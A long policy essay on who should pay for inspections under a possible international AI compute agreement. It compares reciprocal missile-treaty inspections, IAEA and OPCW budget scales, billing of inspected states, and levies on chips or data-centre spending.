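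The second break lasted much longer, and inspections did not resume after the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia suspended them, citing travel restrictions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Whether or not that complaint was justified, a government cannot use its right to inspect if its teams cannot travel. Inspectors need visas and permission to fly, and often a place to stop on the way. American START teams travelled through Darmstadt in Germany and the Yokota air base in Japan, both in allied countries. A state without allies near its rival may find the same quota harder to use.

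On 31 January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections, its first finding of a Russian breach of the treaty, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Three weeks later, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. In response, the United States had stopped facilitating Russian inspections on its territory by June, according to the State Department (2023). It continued to notify Russia of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

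The retaliation did not restore access. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) found that Russia was still failing to facilitate inspections and that the United States could not certify Russia's compliance with the treaty. New START's five-year extension expired in February 2026.

The threat of retaliation works only on a government that wants to keep its own inspectors abroad. By 2023 Russia had apparently decided that it could do without them, so the American response did it little harm, and neither side could now inspect the other. A political break had ended the inspections, even though separate budgets had protected them from a shortage of money. A government can also turn away an international agency's inspectors, so an agency might not have done better. But it would still have existed, with trained staff ready to return.

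### When one side cannot afford its quota

The United States and Russia are a favourable test of this arrangement because both have large military establishments and badly wanted to know about each other's missiles. A poorer party would face considerable costs before its first inspection. Under New START, at least two members of every team had to speak the host's language, and each side needed enough qualified citizens to fill teams at short notice and to escort the teams it received. START I allowed each side to list up to 400 inspectors, but a government with 20 suitable people could not have used most of that allowance.

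START I kept some costs down by letting teams arrive on scheduled commercial flights, so a country did not need its own aircraft. If a team planned to count the warheads on deployed missiles and learned before leaving the airport that none were in the areas it wanted to inspect, it could choose another site or go home, and the abandoned visit did not count against the quota. But its government still had to pay for the flight, which matters more to a party that can afford four trips than to one that can afford 18.

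Unequal national technical means, such as satellites, widen the gap. A state with good satellites can send its inspectors where it sees that something has changed, while a state without them has to choose sites more or less blindly, so each of its visits is likely to reveal less. The poorer party also loses more when inspections stop. The Federation of American Scientists judged that satellites and other intelligence, together with the notifications that the two sides were still exchanging, had provided adequate verification during the first year without inspections. This was plausible for two countries with advanced satellites, but a party without them would lose most of its information about the other side, so its threat to answer obstruction in kind would be weak.

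States can make up part of the difference by pooling their inspectors. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe. Its rules, the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), allow a team to include inspectors from other member states. A small country can place one or two people on an ally's team and see the site for itself without paying for a whole mission. However, the ally organising the trip will usually decide where it goes, and may not share the small country's suspicions.

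After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had the right to inspect American sites under START I, and each took part in some of the inspections by agreement among the four, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012). They divided the INF inspections in the United States in a similar way. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had inherited one INF site each. American inspectors visited both sites before their elimination, but neither country inspected any American sites in return.

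### American and Chinese inspectors in data centres

The MIRI draft agreement on AI adopts much of this approach. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will not trust each other, so each must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. A technical body would coordinate verification, but the agreement would also support each country's independent efforts. The coalition's authorities would approve and monitor the larger permitted training runs. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would search for undeclared chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

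If each government inspected the other at its own expense, neither would have to rely on a third party's word that its rival was not secretly building a more powerful system, and neither could weaken the other's inspectors by withholding money from a common fund. But three features of the missile treaties would be hard to reproduce in an agreement on AI.

The first is the low and roughly equal cost of staffing. Under the INF Treaty each side watched one factory, so the bills for permanent monitoring were broadly similar. Scher and colleagues envisage ongoing access to chips, which could at first mean resident staff at every large data centre. Suppose again that state A has 100 declared data centres and state B has 20, and that each keeps 30 people at each of the other's sites, the INF Treaty's maximum. B would pay for 3,000 resident inspectors and A for 600. START I limited each side's list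 of monitors to 300 people, enough for only ten such sites. A data centre might need far fewer than 30 inspectors, especially once sensors can do part of the work, but the ratio would stay the same. When the inspecting party pays, the country with less computing to inspect faces the larger bill.

The two sides might accept this if the country with fewer data centres were also the more worried one. Or they might follow the rule for short visits and have the host pay for lodging and local transport. That would move some of the cost back to the country with more data centres, but each side would still pay its own inspectors' salaries. Inspectors would also still be hard to find, because the work requires engineers who can tell what a large cluster is computing, and AI companies compete for the same engineers.

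Missile inspectors also had less need to see secrets. A missile is big and has to leave the factory through a gate, so the inspectors in Utah and Votkinsk could learn most of what they needed by weighing and measuring vehicles from outside. When a truck carried a missile in a closed canister, the INF Treaty let them look inside only eight times a year. A trained AI model can leave a data centre through a cable, so an inspector at the gate would learn almost nothing. Inspectors would have to work near the chips or rely on devices attached to the chips, and they might then also learn about military projects or commercial designs.

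Governments may want more control over which rival inspectors stay for a long time. Under START I, the host could reject a short-term inspector only on narrow grounds, but it could turn down a permanent monitor simply because it found the person unacceptable. A similar veto in an AI agreement would let each side exclude the other's best engineers, who would be the most likely to detect a violation and the most able to steal something. A government could then be unable to send the inspectors it wanted, even if it had all the money it needed for inspection.

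The other difference is that missile forces change slowly, so the United States could tolerate a year without inspections and still have a good idea of what Russia had. A training run may take only a few months, so a developer could start and finish a forbidden one while a dispute over visas or equipment kept inspectors out. Retaliating by barring the other side's inspectors would make matters worse, since neither country would then be inspected. An AI agreement that relied on reciprocal inspection would therefore need some monitoring that continued through a dispute, such as sensors that neither side could switch off without the other noticing.

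### Countries that would host inspectors but not send them

Many of the missiles banned by the INF Treaty were based in allied countries. American and Soviet inspectors could enter through airports in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Britain, the two German states and Czechoslovakia. None of these countries was a party to the treaty. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, they had to consent to the inspections, but only the two superpowers were legally responsible for carrying out the treaty. Some of the allies also owned similar missiles and chose to give them up, but the INF inspection system did not verify the destruction of those missiles.

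A reciprocal AI agreement could put many more countries in this position. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to cover as much of the world as possible, because they expect a halt by the United States and China alone would last only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Yet to keep decisions quick, the council governing the agreement would start with only the United States and China as members. It could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The draft also gives special consideration to independent verification by the two initial members.

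A country that hosts data centres but has few AI specialists would then open its sites to foreign inspectors and depend on two rivals, the United States and China, to report honestly about themselves. Each rival would have good reason to expose the other, but the two could also agree to overlook violations that suited them both, such as letting each other's training runs go slightly over the limit. The INF and START rules would not help an outsider find out, because they let the inspecting government decide whether to share its inspectors' findings. Other countries could see some of the evidence at modest cost if their inspectors had places on American or Chinese teams and the right to report home. Someone would still have to pay to train those inspectors, and the United States and China would have to accept more foreigners near their chips.

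## A common agency paid for by all members

A common agency gives many countries one set of inspectors, who work for the organisation rather than for any government, and every member can use the inspectors' conclusions. The IAEA runs its safeguards this way, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention the same way. When two governments inspect each other, other countries learn only what those two choose to tell them.

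### Why countries pool their inspectors

If 30 states inspected one another directly, each would have 29 others to visit, and their treaty would have to cover 870 pairings of inspector and host. A common agency would need one inspectorate for all 30 hosts. It would also pay once for research, laboratories and training that 30 governments would otherwise duplicate. That saving would matter for AI because much of the inspection equipment does not exist yet.

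*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate but still a minority. The three researchers, who are connected with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, explain the difference by saying that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Their figures cover what negotiators chose and don't measure how well it worked.

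A common agency can also apply the same standard to every member. When American and Russian officials inspected each other's bases, each side could suspect the other of being stricter. An agency can send the same team to both countries, with the same instruments and the same definition of a violation. If the team reports a violation, the accused government will find it harder to blame its rival.

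Poorer members probably gain the most. In the earlier example, state A had little chance of being caught because state B could afford so few visits. If both paid into an agency according to their wealth, B's budget would no longer limit how closely A was watched.

### How an agency divides the bill

Agencies usually split their costs by a scale of assessments, which sets the percentage each member pays. Many start from the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, which is meant to reflect each country's capacity to pay. The current UN scale covers 2025 to 2027. No member pays less than 0.001 per cent, and no least developed country pays more than 0.01 per cent, according to a summary by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation. The United States pays the most, at 22 per cent.

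The IAEA has to adjust these rates because its membership differs slightly from the UN's. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), which contains the Director General's proposal for 2026, sets out the steps. The US rate rises from 22 to 25 per cent, and the 21 smallest payers stay at 0.001 per cent each. That leaves 74.979 per cent for the other members, whose UN rates add up to 77.944 per cent. The agency therefore multiplies each of their UN rates by 74.979/77.944, or about 0.962, to get the member's base rate.

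China's UN rate is 20.004 per cent, so its base rate is 20.004 × 0.962, or 19.243 per cent. The IAEA then applies this to the two parts of its budget separately. Safeguards make up €172.4 million of the amount it proposed to charge members for 2026, and everything else makes up €266.6 million. China owes 19.243 per cent of each, which comes to €33.2 million for safeguards and €51.3 million for the rest, or €84.5 million in all. (Members pay partly in euros and partly in dollars, and these totals count one dollar as one euro, as the agency's own do.)

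The French edition of the same document, the IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), lists the figures by country.

| Member | UN rate | IAEA base rate | Safeguards contribution, 2026 | Total contribution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 25.000% | €43.1 million | €109.8 million |
| China | 20.004% | 19.243% | €33.2 million | €84.5 million |
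| Germany | 5.692% | 5.475% | €9.4 million | €24.0 million |
| Viet Nam | 0.159% | 0.153% | €0.23 million | €0.64 million |

At the bottom of the scale, Burundi owes about €1,500 a year for safeguards, which would hardly pay for one inspector's trip. Yet it can rely on the same conclusions about other countries as the United States does.

Because the scale follows national income, a member's payment is almost unrelated to how much inspection it receives. The base rates of the United States and China add up to 44 per cent, but in 2022 the two countries together had only three facilities under IAEA safeguards, so most of their money pays for inspections in other countries. A country with a modest income and a large nuclear industry hosts many inspections and pays a small share of their cost.

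A formula can also shift large costs between governments without their renegotiating the principle behind it. In 2021 China's share of the IAEA's regular budget was 11.6 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021). By 2026 it was 19.2 per cent. China's UN rate had risen as its economy grew, and it had lost the last of the discount on safeguards that the agency gave poorer members.

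### The quarrel over paying to be inspected

IAEA members call that discount "shielding". It grew out of the 1971 decision to hold down developing countries' safeguards payments. Mayhew and Kirsten explain in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* that these countries made up most of the states that had to accept safeguards under the NPT, and that the remaining members paid more than their ordinary shares to cover the difference. Poor countries had a clear case for relief, since they had given up nuclear weapons, had to let inspectors verify this, and would otherwise have been billed for the inspectors' work.

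The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1995) made the rules more precise. A member was shielded if its national product per head was below a third of the average of the 15 richest members and it was not among the ten members with the highest base rates. After a transition, a shielded member would pay half its base rate towards safeguards and would not have to contribute to any increase in the safeguards budget beyond inflation.

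The exemption from budget growth probably did more to restrain inspection than the half rate did. Shielded members could support hiring more inspectors at no cost to themselves, because the unshielded members had to pay for all of them. The unshielded members already had the largest bills and much of the influence over the budget, and the exemption gave them an extra reason to refuse an increase.

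In 2000 the IAEA's General Conference decided to phase out shielding. The agency's paper *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000) sorted shielded members into four groups by comparing their national product per head with the average of the 15 richest members.

| Group | Years over which relief ends |
|---|---|
| Above 20 per cent of the average | 7 |
| From 11 to 20 per cent | 12 |
| Below 11 per cent, but not a least developed country | 17 |
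| Least developed countries | 25 |

The phase-out was due to start in 2004 but did not begin until 2006. The resolution also froze the list of shielded members. The 1995 rules had excluded the ten largest payers from relief, but China was in the third group when the list froze. It therefore kept a shrinking discount until 2024, although it was already the second-largest payer in 2021.

Very little of the relief is left. In 2026, 41 members still pay a reduced rate, 88 per cent of what they would otherwise owe for safeguards. This saves them about €71,000 a year in total and costs Germany about €6,000. If all 122 members on the frozen list still paid half, the relief would total nearly €28 million, and China would receive more than half of it.

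Shielding reduced what some members paid for inspections but did not change any member's duty to accept them. A government may accept inspection as a condition of joining a treaty and still think that the countries it is reassuring should pay. Governments that held this view won a discount that has lasted, in some form, for more than half a century. Any AI agency that inspected data centres in poorer countries could expect the same demand. Charging those countries a lower rate would do less harm than exempting them from increases in the inspection budget, because every member would still pay something towards an additional inspector.

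### Do members fund what needs inspecting?

Critics of common budgets can argue that members decide what they are willing to spend and then fit the inspections to that amount. The IAEA's budget process gives this objection some support. According to Shea's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (2006), the agency estimates each year what its required inspections will cost, drawing on guidance from the Director General and informal signals from the Geneva Group, the countries that pay most of the budget. Shea writes that the guidance sometimes reflects what the Director General senses "the traffic will bear".

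According to Shea, governments resist budget increases because their treasuries have other demands to meet and because they worry that a stronger international organisation might one day act against their interests. Shea adds that developing countries value the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear technology, so an increase for safeguards generally has to be balanced by support for that work. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, the balance between promoting nuclear technology and policing it is usually the main obstacle to agreement in budget talks.

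The share of the regular budget spent on safeguards looks negotiated. In Mayhew and Kirsten's figures, it stayed between 38 and 40 per cent every year from 2014 to 2023, and the proposal for 2026 puts it at 39 per cent. If the agency had rebuilt its budget each year from an estimate of what needed inspecting, the share would probably have varied more, although it could have stayed steady by chance if other programmes' needs grew at about the same pace.

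The budget's effect on inspections is easier to see at the OPCW. Its members also pay on the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership (OPCW, 2025). Because nearly every country belongs, the United States and China pay close to their UN rates of 22 and 20 per cent, which makes them the largest payers here too. For years the organisation carried out 241 inspections a year at chemical industry sites. India (2025) complained that the budget provided for only 210 in 2026, with a return to 241 in 2027.

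That is a 13 per cent cut for a single year, and the need for inspection is unlikely to have dropped for just that year. In an earlier statement, *Administrative and Financial Matters*, India welcomed the effort to freeze the budget in cash terms but said 241 inspections would have fitted within the freeze. If so, the cut was partly a choice about which activities to protect. India also suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short in 2027.

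Governments may support a budget freeze even when they expect the agency to need more money. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's budget committee in May, the European Union warned that the agency would probably need more funding because the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards kept growing. It said that repeated cash freezes were cuts in real terms and could not continue without affecting the agency's work. The EU still supported another freeze for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus". According to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, some governments have insisted on low regular budgets regardless of the real costs, while paying voluntarily for the programmes they considered vital.

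Defenders of the common budget can fairly reply that the treaty limits how far members can cut it. The IAEA must apply safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states that have signed the standard agreement, and members must pay their assessed shares so that it can. Shea considers this a reliable source of income once members have set the amount. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, inspections must also be paid for from the regular budget, so they do not depend on a donor's interest in a particular country.

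The agency's response to years of tight budgets suggests that this protection was real. The safeguards department gave inspectors computers, had plant operators submit their records electronically, and based more staff in regional offices so that they spent more of their time inspecting. It changed some of its rules to require less work. It also reduced or dropped optional inspections, and Shea gives those in the nuclear-weapon states as an example. Members agreed to a substantial increase in the safeguards budget only after years of persuasion.

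The objection therefore seems right about the total budget, which members do set by bargaining. It is less convincing about the inspections that a treaty makes compulsory, which survived when money was short. But an alarmed government can simply spend more on its own inspectors, while the IAEA needs a two-thirds majority in both its board and its General Conference to raise its budget.

The IAEA's compulsory duty to inspect does not extend to the leading powers, and a duty with the same limit would do little for an agreement between the United States and China.

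### The AI agencies that researchers have proposed

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has the clearest funding rule of the proposals for an AI inspectorate. Its third article would fund the coalition's regular budget from assessed contributions by members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The Council would set the scale of contributions and adopt the budget, both only by consensus.

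Ordinary members of the coalition would pay nothing under this clause, a more generous arrangement than shielding. This would avoid a dispute like the IAEA's long one over charging poor countries for their own inspection. But ordinary members would also have no vote on the size of the inspectorate, or on how it divided its time between their data centres and those of the two powers.

The consensus rule would make the coalition's budget depend heavily on relations between the United States and China. Either country could block the budget, including an increase meant for closer inspection of its own data centres, whereas no single member can block the IAEA's budget. Under the draft, a change does not take effect if the Council cannot agree on it. That might keep the previous year's budget in force during a dispute, but in the first year there would be no earlier budget to use.

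The two payers would also be the two countries with the most to inspect, unlike at the IAEA, where the largest payers host very few inspections. If they cut the budget, both would save money and face less scrutiny. Only their distrust of each other would deter them. That may well be enough, but if the distrust faded, a third country that depended on the inspections could not supply more money.

Scher and colleagues do not choose a scale, and the possible ones would produce very different shares. If the two countries split the cost in proportion to their UN rates, the United States would pay 52 per cent and China 48 per cent. Under a split by number of sites, the country with 100 declared data centres in the earlier example would pay 83 per cent and the country with 20 would pay 17 per cent. Each government could find a principle that favoured it, and neither could outvote the other.

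The draft also requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be physically present and give written approval before any training run above 10^22 calculations begins anywhere in the coalition. The budget clause does not specify whether the common budget would cover these inspectors or the two governments would pay them directly. If the governments paid, much of the system would work like the reciprocal inspections under the missile treaties, and the common agency would mainly coordinate the inspections.

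*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. It would set safety standards for the most advanced AI, monitor compliance, and promote research and the sharing of AI's benefits. Belfield leaves data-centre inspections to the last of five phases and would confine them to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check a random selection of chips to make sure nobody had tampered with the remote monitoring. The proposal would need far fewer visits than the MIRI draft.

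Belfield gives no budget for the agency and does not say who would pay for it. The sum he mentions, a €500 million fund proposed by a French government commission, was for AI in the public interest, not inspection. His plan to combine inspection with benefit-sharing copies the IAEA's double mission and would probably lead to the same quarrel over the budget. Poorer members could reasonably ask for more spending on access to AI each time richer members asked for more inspectors.

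Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is the more likely outcome, because of general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to chip export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. If contributions followed the IAEA's scale, the other members would have to cover China's 19 per cent share. More importantly, the agency could not inspect China, so inspection of the two main powers would not be comparable however the members divided the bill.

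Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, with a monitoring network as its main tool. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. Inspectors would visit sites to follow up anomalies and requests from members, and would also make routine visits to the largest facilities. Their precedent for the network is the test-ban treaty organisation, which has 337 monitoring facilities. They do not propose a budget or a way of sharing it.

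An assessed budget would suit the network, because most of its costs would arise whether or not anyone was under suspicion. Challenge inspections would be harder to budget for. The researchers want unusual computing activity to trigger them automatically, since governments tend not to accuse a state that has a powerful ally. This would remove one political obstacle, but nobody could predict how many inspections each year would require. With a fixed budget and no reserve, the agency might run out of money for inspections before the end of the year and have to ignore some alarms.

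Salaries would be another difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. A staff of that size would cost about $8 million to $13 million a year at existing rates and about $50 million at the lower end of industry pay. Wealthy governments could afford this, but they would have to agree to pay inspectors several times what other international civil servants earn.

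## The inspected party or its industry pays

Members of the OPCW share most of its costs, but a country that owns chemical weapons also pays separately for the inspectors who verify their destruction. The argument for this is that whoever creates the need for inspection should pay for it. A country with no chemical weapons, or no large data centres, gives inspectors little to do and can reasonably object to paying for them.

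A fee on every new data centre would also let an inspectorate hire more people as the industry expanded, without asking its members for a larger budget. Shea made this case for nuclear power in 2006, proposing a surcharge set as a fixed percentage of a price such as the cost of generating electricity. The rate would be the same in every country and the income would keep up with inflation, so governments would not have to renegotiate the surcharge. A surcharge of 1 per cent would have raised about $700 million a year in the United States alone, almost six times what the IAEA spent on verification worldwide in 2005.

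### How the OPCW bills countries with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Paragraph 16 of OPCW's *Article IV* makes each member pay to destroy its own chemical weapons and "also meet the costs of verification of storage and destruction", unless the Executive Council of 41 member states decides otherwise. Article V applies the same rule to the factories that made the weapons. Neither article covers inspections of ordinary chemical plants, so the common budget pays for them.

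Countries that already inspect each other are an exception. If the Council finds their bilateral arrangement adequate, the OPCW limits itself to complementary checks, and all members pay for those on the UN scale. An AI agreement could copy this by having the United States and China pay for their inspections of each other, while a wider group of countries pays for an agency to check that those inspections are sound.

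The OPCW bills a country after inspecting it. According to its 2024 accounts, it charges for inspectors' salaries, air fares, daily allowances, interpretation and cargo. The country has 90 days to pay, and the general budget covers the costs in the meantime. The OPCW also has to estimate a year ahead how much it will get back, which depends on how fast countries destroy their weapons.

The OPCW budgeted for 17.9 million Dutch guilders, or about €8 million, in income from these bills in 2000 (OPCW 2001). The Acronym Institute reported that the OPCW had overestimated the cost of these inspections, and that the money would have come too late even if every country had paid at once. In January 2001 the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, warned of a deficit of €6 million to €7 million for that year.

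Countries did not pay at once. By June 2002, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, countries with chemical weapons facilities owed more than $2 million for inspections over the previous two years. The United States owed more than $1.4 million of this, and it and Russia together owed more than 80 per cent. The US government can't have lacked the money. GAO blamed the OPCW's deficits partly on these late payments, but also on unpaid membership contributions and underestimated staff costs.

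Late payment by the countries with chemical weapons helped to reduce inspection of chemical plants in countries without such weapons. The OPCW carried out fewer inspections in 2001 than it had scheduled, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Annual Report Cites Progress, Problems*. In 2005, in remarks published by Scoop, the US ambassador to the organisation, Eric Javits, recalled that it had been forced to "savagely cut" spending on industry inspections, among other things. He warned that the same could happen again if expected income from destruction sites never arrived.

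Income that varies with activity can also fall quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) lists the United States' bill for these inspections as €3.5 million in fiscal year 2018, €352,000 in 2019 and €972,000 in 2020. From 2023 to 2024, the OPCW's income from all such bills fell by 93 per cent, from €1.69 million to €0.12 million. Its spending on inspections fell by only 13 per cent, from €21.2 million to €18.5 million, because it still had chemical plants to inspect. An inspectorate with permanent staff therefore needs some income that does not depend on each year's workload.

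In principle, the bills also gave countries a reason to finish destroying their weapons, because the bills would then stop. They do not seem to have made the United States finish sooner. The convention allowed extensions only until April 2012, according to the Italian institute IAI, but in 2021 the United States still did not expect to finish until 2023. A few million euros a year was probably too little to matter compared with the difficulty and cost of destroying the weapons.

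### Payers who cannot pay or cannot refuse

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war. An adviser to the OPCW's Director-General told Reuters that "the Syrians are broke" and that everyone knew this when they made the deal, according to Firstpost's *OPCW has only one months worth of money for Syrian nuclear disarmament*. (The weapons were chemical, despite the headline.) The United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland paid into a fund for the mission.

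The OPCW billed Syria anyway. Its *Cash Situation and the Use of the Working Capital Fund* (2020) lists what countries owed for these inspections at the end of August that year.

| Country | Unpaid inspection bills, 31 August 2020 |
|---|---|
| Syria | €4.37 million |
| United States | €1.64 million |
| Libya | €0.47 million |
| Iraq | €0.08 million |
| Total | €6.56 million |

Of this total, €3.7 million had been outstanding since 2014. The OPCW had already spent the money, so its other members were in effect lending it to the debtors.

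Donors have continued to pay for the work in Syria. In 2024 their contributions to the Syria missions fund provided €6.0 million of the OPCW's revenue, about 49 times what it billed all countries with chemical weapons. Even so, only seven of the 26 issues the OPCW had identified in Syria's declarations were resolved by April 2026. If inspections had depended on Syria's ability to pay, a country under strong suspicion would have received very few. An AI agreement that charged the inspected party would likewise need a reserve in case a party could not pay, although the United States and China could both afford their bills.

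After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations came to fund its weapons inspections in Iraq from Iraqi oil revenue, which buyers paid into an account under UN control. Iraq, defeated and under sanctions, could neither withhold the money nor use it to bargain over the number of inspectors. The United States and China would not accept an arrangement imposed in this way, but they could agree to pay into a similar account before inspections began. An AI agency would then avoid the wait for repayment that the OPCW faces.

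### Why the IAEA did not charge by the inspection

In 1990 a working group of IAEA members discussed how to share the cost of safeguards, working mainly from a paper by Cuba. The paper listed factors that might determine a country's share, including whether the country had nuclear weapons, how many of its plants needed safeguards, and how many days inspectors spent there.

The group's report also gives enough figures to estimate such charges. The IAEA expected to spend $57.4 million on safeguards in 1991, for 10,900 days of inspection at 962 installations. A charge covering the whole budget would have been about $5,300 per day of inspection, or about $60,000 per installation.

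If the remaining non-nuclear-weapon states had accepted full safeguards, a daily fee would have charged them for all the inspection work they required, but a flat fee per installation would have charged them for much less of it. The IAEA estimated that covering these states would add 77 installations and 3,000 days of inspection. That is about 39 days for each added installation, compared with an average of 11 at the existing ones.

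In May 1990 the group agreed on six principles, including relief for countries with limited means, but left the specific criteria for later. The rules the IAEA adopted in 1995 were based on national wealth instead of the number of plants or inspection days.

The IAEA most likely did not charge by inspection because doing so would have unfairly shifted costs from the United States to countries that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection. In 1984 the United States was due to pay $8.8 million towards safeguards, about 27 per cent of the total. With a daily fee, it would have owed nothing for routine inspections in the early 1990s, when the IAEA selected no American plants.

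Belgium wanted the five nuclear-weapon states, along with Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats at the IAEA, to pay for all growth in the safeguards budget beyond inflation. It argued that they should pay because none of the seven had to accept full safeguards. The IAEA estimated that inspecting them fully would cost an extra $75 million. Belgium reckoned that an inspected country spent at least a dollar of its own for every dollar the agency spent there, so it put the seven countries' saving at $75 million or more. Italy wanted the members with the most advanced nuclear technology to pay for the growth, because they benefited most from nuclear energy.

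These proposals differed on who creates the need for inspection. Cuba's list allowed for charging the country with the plants, while Belgium wanted to charge the countries that escaped full inspection. An agreement that applied the same AI limits to the United States and China would avoid much of this dispute, because each would have sites to be inspected and would want the other's inspected.

### A levy on data-centre spending or on chips

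AI companies spend so much that a very small levy would raise a large sum. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A 0.1 per cent levy on that spending would have raised about $725 million.

At one dollar to the euro, that is about two-thirds more than the €439 million the IAEA proposed to charge its members for 2026, and more than four times the portion for safeguards. A tax the companies would hardly notice could therefore pay for a bigger inspectorate than any existing one for nuclear material.

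But capital spending is a crude measure of what needs inspecting. It covers buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI chips, and the companies do not spend it all in one country. All four are American, so the levy would have to cover Chinese companies too to be roughly fair. The levy would also depend on new construction rather than the chips already in use. If an agreement slowed the industry and spending fell by 90 per cent, the levy would raise only $72.5 million, but inspectors would still have to watch every existing data centre.

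A yearly charge on each declared chip would be steadier. If countries declared a total of 10 million chips, each with the computing power of one H100, a charge of $72.50 per chip would raise the same $725 million. The charge would be about 0.2 per cent of the roughly $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025. It would have to depend on computing power, because under a flat fee per chip a company could pay less by replacing its chips with fewer, faster ones.

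### Would the levy distort inspection?

Companies would probably pass the charge on to customers. Shea notes that operators of nuclear plants may do the same with safeguards costs. Some of those companies' customers live in countries with no large data centres, so the principle that the inspected party pays would hold only in part. At these rates, though, prices would barely change, and the inspectorate would receive the same income whoever ultimately paid.

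A charge on declared chips also gives owners a reason to declare fewer. Hiding 100,000 chips would save $7.25 million a year, but the chips would have cost about $3.1 billion. Few companies would risk hardware worth that much for such a small saving, and a government hiding chips for a secret training run would have much stronger reasons than avoiding the charge. The charge is more likely to cause disputes over borderline cases, such as old chips or chips in storage. Inspectors could compare declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Undeclared chips bring in no money, so the charge on declared chips would also have to pay for the search for hidden ones.

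Shea also suggested that companies that export nuclear plants supply the safeguards equipment and include its cost in the price of the plant. Likewise, chip makers could build monitoring hardware into their products or pay a fee on each sale. There are far fewer chip makers than data-centre owners, so evasion would be harder. But a fee on sales would miss the millions of chips already installed, and it would fail if makers in one country stayed out.

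A more serious problem is that whoever pays may gain influence over the inspectors. The companies that signed the accord with the US administration are to hire their own external auditors, who may then worry about losing a client. A country billed by the OPCW does not hire the inspectors it pays for, but it can delay payment. An AI levy would probably give governments the same power, because an international agency could not easily tax American or Chinese companies itself. Their governments would collect the levy and could stop passing it on.

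A charge per chip would also make the country with more computing pay more. If state A's 100 data centres and state B's 20 in the earlier example all held equal numbers of chips, A would pay $604 million of the $725 million and B $121 million. This five-to-one ratio is the same as the ratio of visits that gave both countries an equal chance of being caught, so each country's payments would match the inspection it needed. A's government might still complain that it was paying mostly for inspections of itself.

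That match does not require each country's payments to fund its own inspections. If country A's payments funded only the inspections in A, A could reduce those inspections by paying late. With a common fund, the agency would not have to cut inspections in A to cover a shortfall, but it would have to decide where to cut. The OPCW's experience in 2001 suggests that the agency might cut inspections in countries that had paid in full.

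## Inspecting where the risk is greatest, even if that is unequal

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so someone has to choose which ones they visit. An agreement could give each country the same number of visits, or it could send inspectors wherever a violation is most likely or would do the most harm, even if one country then receives far more visits than another.

### The case for unequal visits

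A limit on AI training matters most at sites with enough chips to break it, and data centres differ greatly in size. In late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing power equivalent to 1,475,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a big Chinese site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000. An inspectorate that visited both equally often would spend as much on the Chinese site, which has about an eighteenth of the capacity. If it concentrated on the largest sites, it could cover a lot of computing power with few visits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September that 86 sites held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

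The likelihood of a violation matters as well as its size. Suppose inspectors believe there is a probability *p* that a country is hiding one violation among *N* similar sites, and that finding it would prevent harm *h*. One visit to a random site then prevents an expected harm of *p* × *h*/*N*. A fixed budget prevents the most harm if each visit goes where this figure is highest, but a rule of equal visits doesn't take *p*, *h* or *N* into account.

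Allocating visits by risk could also encourage governments to cooperate. A government that opened its records and answered questions quickly could expect fewer inspectors, whereas under an equal quota it would host the same number whatever it did.

Governments have long accepted that some nuclear plants need more inspection than others. Australia's 1970 compromise singled out advanced and commercially sensitive plants, and standard safeguards agreements require the IAEA to concentrate on material that a state could readily turn into a weapon. Governments have found it harder to accept that similar plants in different countries might be treated differently.

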